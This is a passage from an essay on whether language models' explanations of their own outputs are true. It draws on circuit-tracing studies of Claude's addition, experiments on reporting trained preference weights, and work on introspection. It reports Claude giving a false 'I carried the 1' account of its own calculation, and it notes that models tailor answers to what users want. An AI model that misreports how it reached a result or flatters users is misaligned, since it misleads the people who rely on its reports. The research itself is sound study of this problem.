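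The signal for "6 plus 9" also appeared in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the signal helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced this signal with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

### How the tracing works

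A model's calculations pass through many layers of simple units, called neurons by analogy with the brain. It is often hard to say what a single neuron does, because it may respond to several things that seem unrelated. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a way around this:

1. Train a substitute network to reproduce the work of the neurons using millions of "features", of which only a few are active at a time.
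2. Look at the texts that activate a feature and give it a label, such as "ends in 9".
3. For a single question, calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. This is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection. Discard the weak connections.
4. Return to the original model, suppress or swap some features, and see whether the output changes as expected.

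For example, the model supplied "Austin" to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, it produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that it had worked out the state first, although it never wrote "Texas".

Until the last step, the method describes the substitute, not the model itself. In a test on a smaller model, the best substitute chose the same next word as the model only half the time. The researchers add corrections so that the substitute's output matches the model's on the question they are studying, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that both use the same mechanism. The method also doesn't explain why the model draws on some earlier words and not others. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts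 they tried.

A more important possible error for the addition example is that this kind of substitute can turn a long chain of steps into several short parallel routes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model whose workings are known. The tracing found parallel routes, which may reflect this error. The experiment with *Polymer* supports the last-digit route, but it doesn't rule out a carrying step that the substitute missed.

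Other models may add differently. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found largely separate circuits for each digit in the models it examined, and suggests that a further mechanism handles carrying. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that LLaMA3-8B's internal activity indicates whether a sum involves a carry, though this doesn't show that the model uses that information. "I carried the one" might be closer to the truth for these models, but if a model would give that reply however it had added the numbers, the reply is right only by luck, if it is right at all.

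### A justification or a report?

The school method shows that 95 is the right answer, and anyone who doubts it can follow the steps. Mathematicians often publish a proof that is much tidier than the way they found the result, and nobody calls the proof false for that reason. So if "How did you get that?" is a request for a justification, the model's reply is correct.

However, the reply is worded as a report, in the past tense and in answer to a question about what happened. Even Freitag, who denies that Mary asserts an explanation when she gives her reason for going to London, treats past-tense explanations as reports. As a report, "I added the ones" is roughly right, since something did combine the 6 with the 9. If the tracing is correct, "carried the 1" is false, because that step never took place. This differs from a case where a model's reasoning leaves out a hint, since everything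 the reasoning does include may still be true.

Perhaps the model reports nothing, because it cannot make assertions. *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts* (2026) argues this on the grounds that language models cannot learn or understand causal relations. Even if that is right, a user who believes the reply will have a false belief about how the model got 95.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method. It had to learn to add "in its head" without such guidance, because nobody writes down how a neural network should do it. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought their shoppers relied on a shared theory about why people choose stockings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Claude "seems to be unaware" of its own strategy. The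 evidence supports the more modest claim that the process that produced the explanation did not draw on the one that produced the sum.

### The woman who carried the one

Suppose a woman adds 36 and 59 in her head and says, "I carried the one." Her explanation leaves out her neurons, which she knows nothing about, but we don't call it false for that reason. Holding the model to a higher standard may seem unfair.

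But a description of the woman's neurons would normally explain how she carried the 1, not show that she didn't. The tracing and the model's own reply both describe the calculation in terms of sums and digits, and they conflict. If scientists could show that the woman had estimated the sum and matched the last digit, and found no sign of a 15 or a carried 1, we would have reason to doubt her explanation too.

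The comparison also fails because carrying is something the woman does. She can stop halfway or mutter "five, carry one", and if she forgets to carry she will get 85. While adding, she knows what she is doing in roughly Anscombe's sense. The model produced "95" in a single pass through its layers, so it could not state one step before going on to the next. If the researchers had asked it to write out the steps before answering, it could have used the written 1 to work out the tens, and the same explanation might then have been true.

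People can make the model's mistake too. Someone who is good at mental arithmetic may add 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, then recite the school method out of habit when a child asks her how she did it.

### Preferences with known weights

One false report doesn't show that models' reports about what drives their outputs are always false. To measure how accurate these reports are, researchers need to know what actually drives an output, and one way to know is to introduce the cause themselves.

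In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, extra training on the choices of 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, always chose between flats. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features, and a negative weight meant the character wanted less of that feature. Like Nora with her two features, the character always chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 choices for each character but not the weights.

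After this training, the weights inferred from the models' new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended ones. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each feature. They asked in separate conversations, so the models could not look back at their choices. Common sense would not have helped either, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer small flats as large ones. The reported weights correlated with the inferred ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the extra training, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

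Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, a little below what Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that nobody had instilled, such as which cereal they would pick for Jean Valjean, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70.

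These reports are much better than the one about carrying. But Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models looked inward. Training the models to choose in a certain way may also have taught them to describe themselves that way, just as a child who learns to share may also pick up the phrase "I like sharing". Jack Lindsey goes further in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He thinks models that describe themselves as risk-seeking after training on risky choices must have used privileged access to their own workings. The more cautious interpretation seems safer, since an accurate description doesn't show where it came from.

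### When the report and the choice share a cause

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for that source. They repeated the training with an open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, and tested it during training. At an early stage, the model chose largely in line with the intended weights but could hardly report them. The weights inferred from its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the inferred ones. Later the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report anything.

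Atkinson and colleagues then compared 32 models that chose well and reported accurately with 32 that chose well but reported inaccurately. For each model, they measured how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to its choices and to its reports. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the two patterns of contribution had an average similarity of 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. The reports depended most on layer 38 in both groups. The choices also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the others.

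This suggests that accurate reports tend to share a source with the choices they describe. However, the two groups overlapped, so we can't use the measure to decide whether to trust a particular model. Some accurate models had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that such a model might be a "correct confabulator", which reports its weights correctly through a process unconnected with its choices.

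Reports can also keep up with changes in behaviour. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to report whether their answer would change without a certain cue, such as a hint. The explanations used as training targets described an earlier version of the same model, and the model's behaviour had since changed slightly. Where the two versions behaved differently, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79, 82 and 63 per cent of the time on three tasks. This happened only if the training also kept the model's behaviour close to that of the earlier version. When the researchers altered the model internally, its answers and explanations tended to shift together, with a correlation of 0.89.

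### Noticing a disturbance

Another type of experiment tests whether models can detect changes inside themselves. Lindsey added the internal pattern for a concept to Claude models' activity and asked whether they noticed anything. The models noticed the change more often than chance would explain. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tried this on four open-weight models and added a condition in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported tampering in that condition too. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models were detecting something unusual rather than the intervention itself.

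In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed how a model processed one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence was affected. It was right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 11.1 per cent for guessing. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1 per cent of the time, and could do better than chance even on an untrained network. The disturbance evidently leaves an obvious trace, so a model may be able to find it without being able to say why it recommended one flat over another.

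Researchers disagree about how much introspection requires. Singh and colleagues want evidence that a model represents its own states rather than merely reacting to them, as an alarm reacts to smoke. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) likewise requires a report to arise from such a representation, without passing through text the model has already written. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only a suitable causal connection between the state and the report. They count a model as introspecting when it works out its "temperature", the setting that controls how random its output is, from the style of text it has just written.

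This affects whether we can rely on an explanation that we have no other way to check, but not whether the explanation is true. A man who concludes from his own behaviour that he is jealous, for example, can be right.

### Does a model have reasons?

In these experiments the models were choosing for Macbeth, and a system that applies weights on someone's behalf doesn't obviously have reasons of its own. The case for saying that models have reasons starts from how such talk helps us explain and predict what they do. Suppose a model that books travel picks a later train, and the traveller's notes mention that she hates early mornings. "It picked the later train because she hates early mornings" makes sense of the booking and lets us predict that the model would have picked the earlier train if the notes had said she had a breakfast meeting. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that a system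 has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it does by attributing them to it. Davidson's radical interpreter takes a similar approach.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we should base any talk of a model's beliefs, desires and intentions on its behaviour, because attempts to find them in its circuits are too fragile. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask both whether models have internal representations and whether they are disposed to act on them. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise common arguments meant to debunk any attribution of a mind to these systems.

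The addition example is a problem for anyone who judges explanations by their predictions alone. The assumption that Claude uses the school method correctly predicts the answer "95", but Claude uses a different method. A defender can reply that we have to test the assumption on more detailed predictions, such as which mistakes the model makes. That seems right, but then a few successful predictions support only a modest claim, for example that the model was trying to give the correct sum.

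Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a model only maps inputs to probable outputs in a way it has learned from data, and that picking among those outputs at random is not a choice. Keshet adds that the outputs get their meaning from people, and that the model does not treat them as commitments or let reasons guide them. Keshet's main concern is moral responsibility, which may require more than having a reason.

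Davidson thought that every human action has a physical description that mentions no reasons, and that people act for reasons all the same, so the point about mapping inputs to outputs is not decisive. The point about commitment is stronger. A man who says he acted because he had promised can expect others to hold him to that reason the next time he makes a promise. Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, takes up the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments, which the speaker must repair or withdraw when they conflict. Muhammad asks whether a model does this or only produces text in the shape of reasons. If a model drops its account of carrying as soon as a user questions it, and would have dropped a true account just as readily, it has made little commitment to either.

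Still, this objection is mostly about *giving* reasons. A toddler who hides behind the sofa because her brother is looking for her has a reason for hiding, though she can't yet take on commitments of Brandom's kind. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More experiments on models are therefore unlikely to settle them on their own.

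### What would make the rationale true

Suppose models can have reasons, at least in an undemanding sense. Whether a model's stated rationale genuinely explains its action still depends on what connects a reason to an action.

If reasons are causes, a model's explanation is true only if the consideration it cites helped to produce the output. "I recommended this flat because it is quiet" is true if the flat's quietness affected the recommendation, however the model came to give that explanation. A confabulated explanation could therefore be true, but it would not express knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause of the choice and the report, which bears on whether the model can report its reason, not on whether it had one. The consideration must also affect the output in the right way, since a fault in a chip can change an answer without giving the model a reason for it.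 Davidson's version of the causal view also requires a desire and a belief, which Keshet would say the model lacks.

The view that reasons are larger activities fits another of Lindsey and colleagues' examples well. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the second line began. Without intervention, the model ended that line with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it ended the line with "habit", and when they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined. In this case, we could say the model chose the earlier words because it was writing a line that would end in "rabbit". A causalist would accept this too, since the researchers established it by intervening. By the same standard,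 "I said 95 because I was answering your question" may be true however the model added the numbers, but "I carried the 1" describes a step it did not perform.

Von Wright's view can't be used to defend the remark about carrying either. An understanding explanation presupposes the facts about what someone did, and whether the model carried a one is such a fact. His view is more useful in the case of the train. The traveller and the model could easily agree that it picked the later train because she hates early mornings. But models often tailor their answers to what a user seems to want, so this agreement may count for as little as a brainwashed man's. How well the explanation fits the model's other choices is a better guide, and researchers can collect thousands of those choices. But von Wright also took an agent's understanding of himself to be basic, and nobody has shown that a model understands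 itself in this sense. If it doesn't, the traveller who explains the booking by her dislike of early mornings has made that connection on her own.
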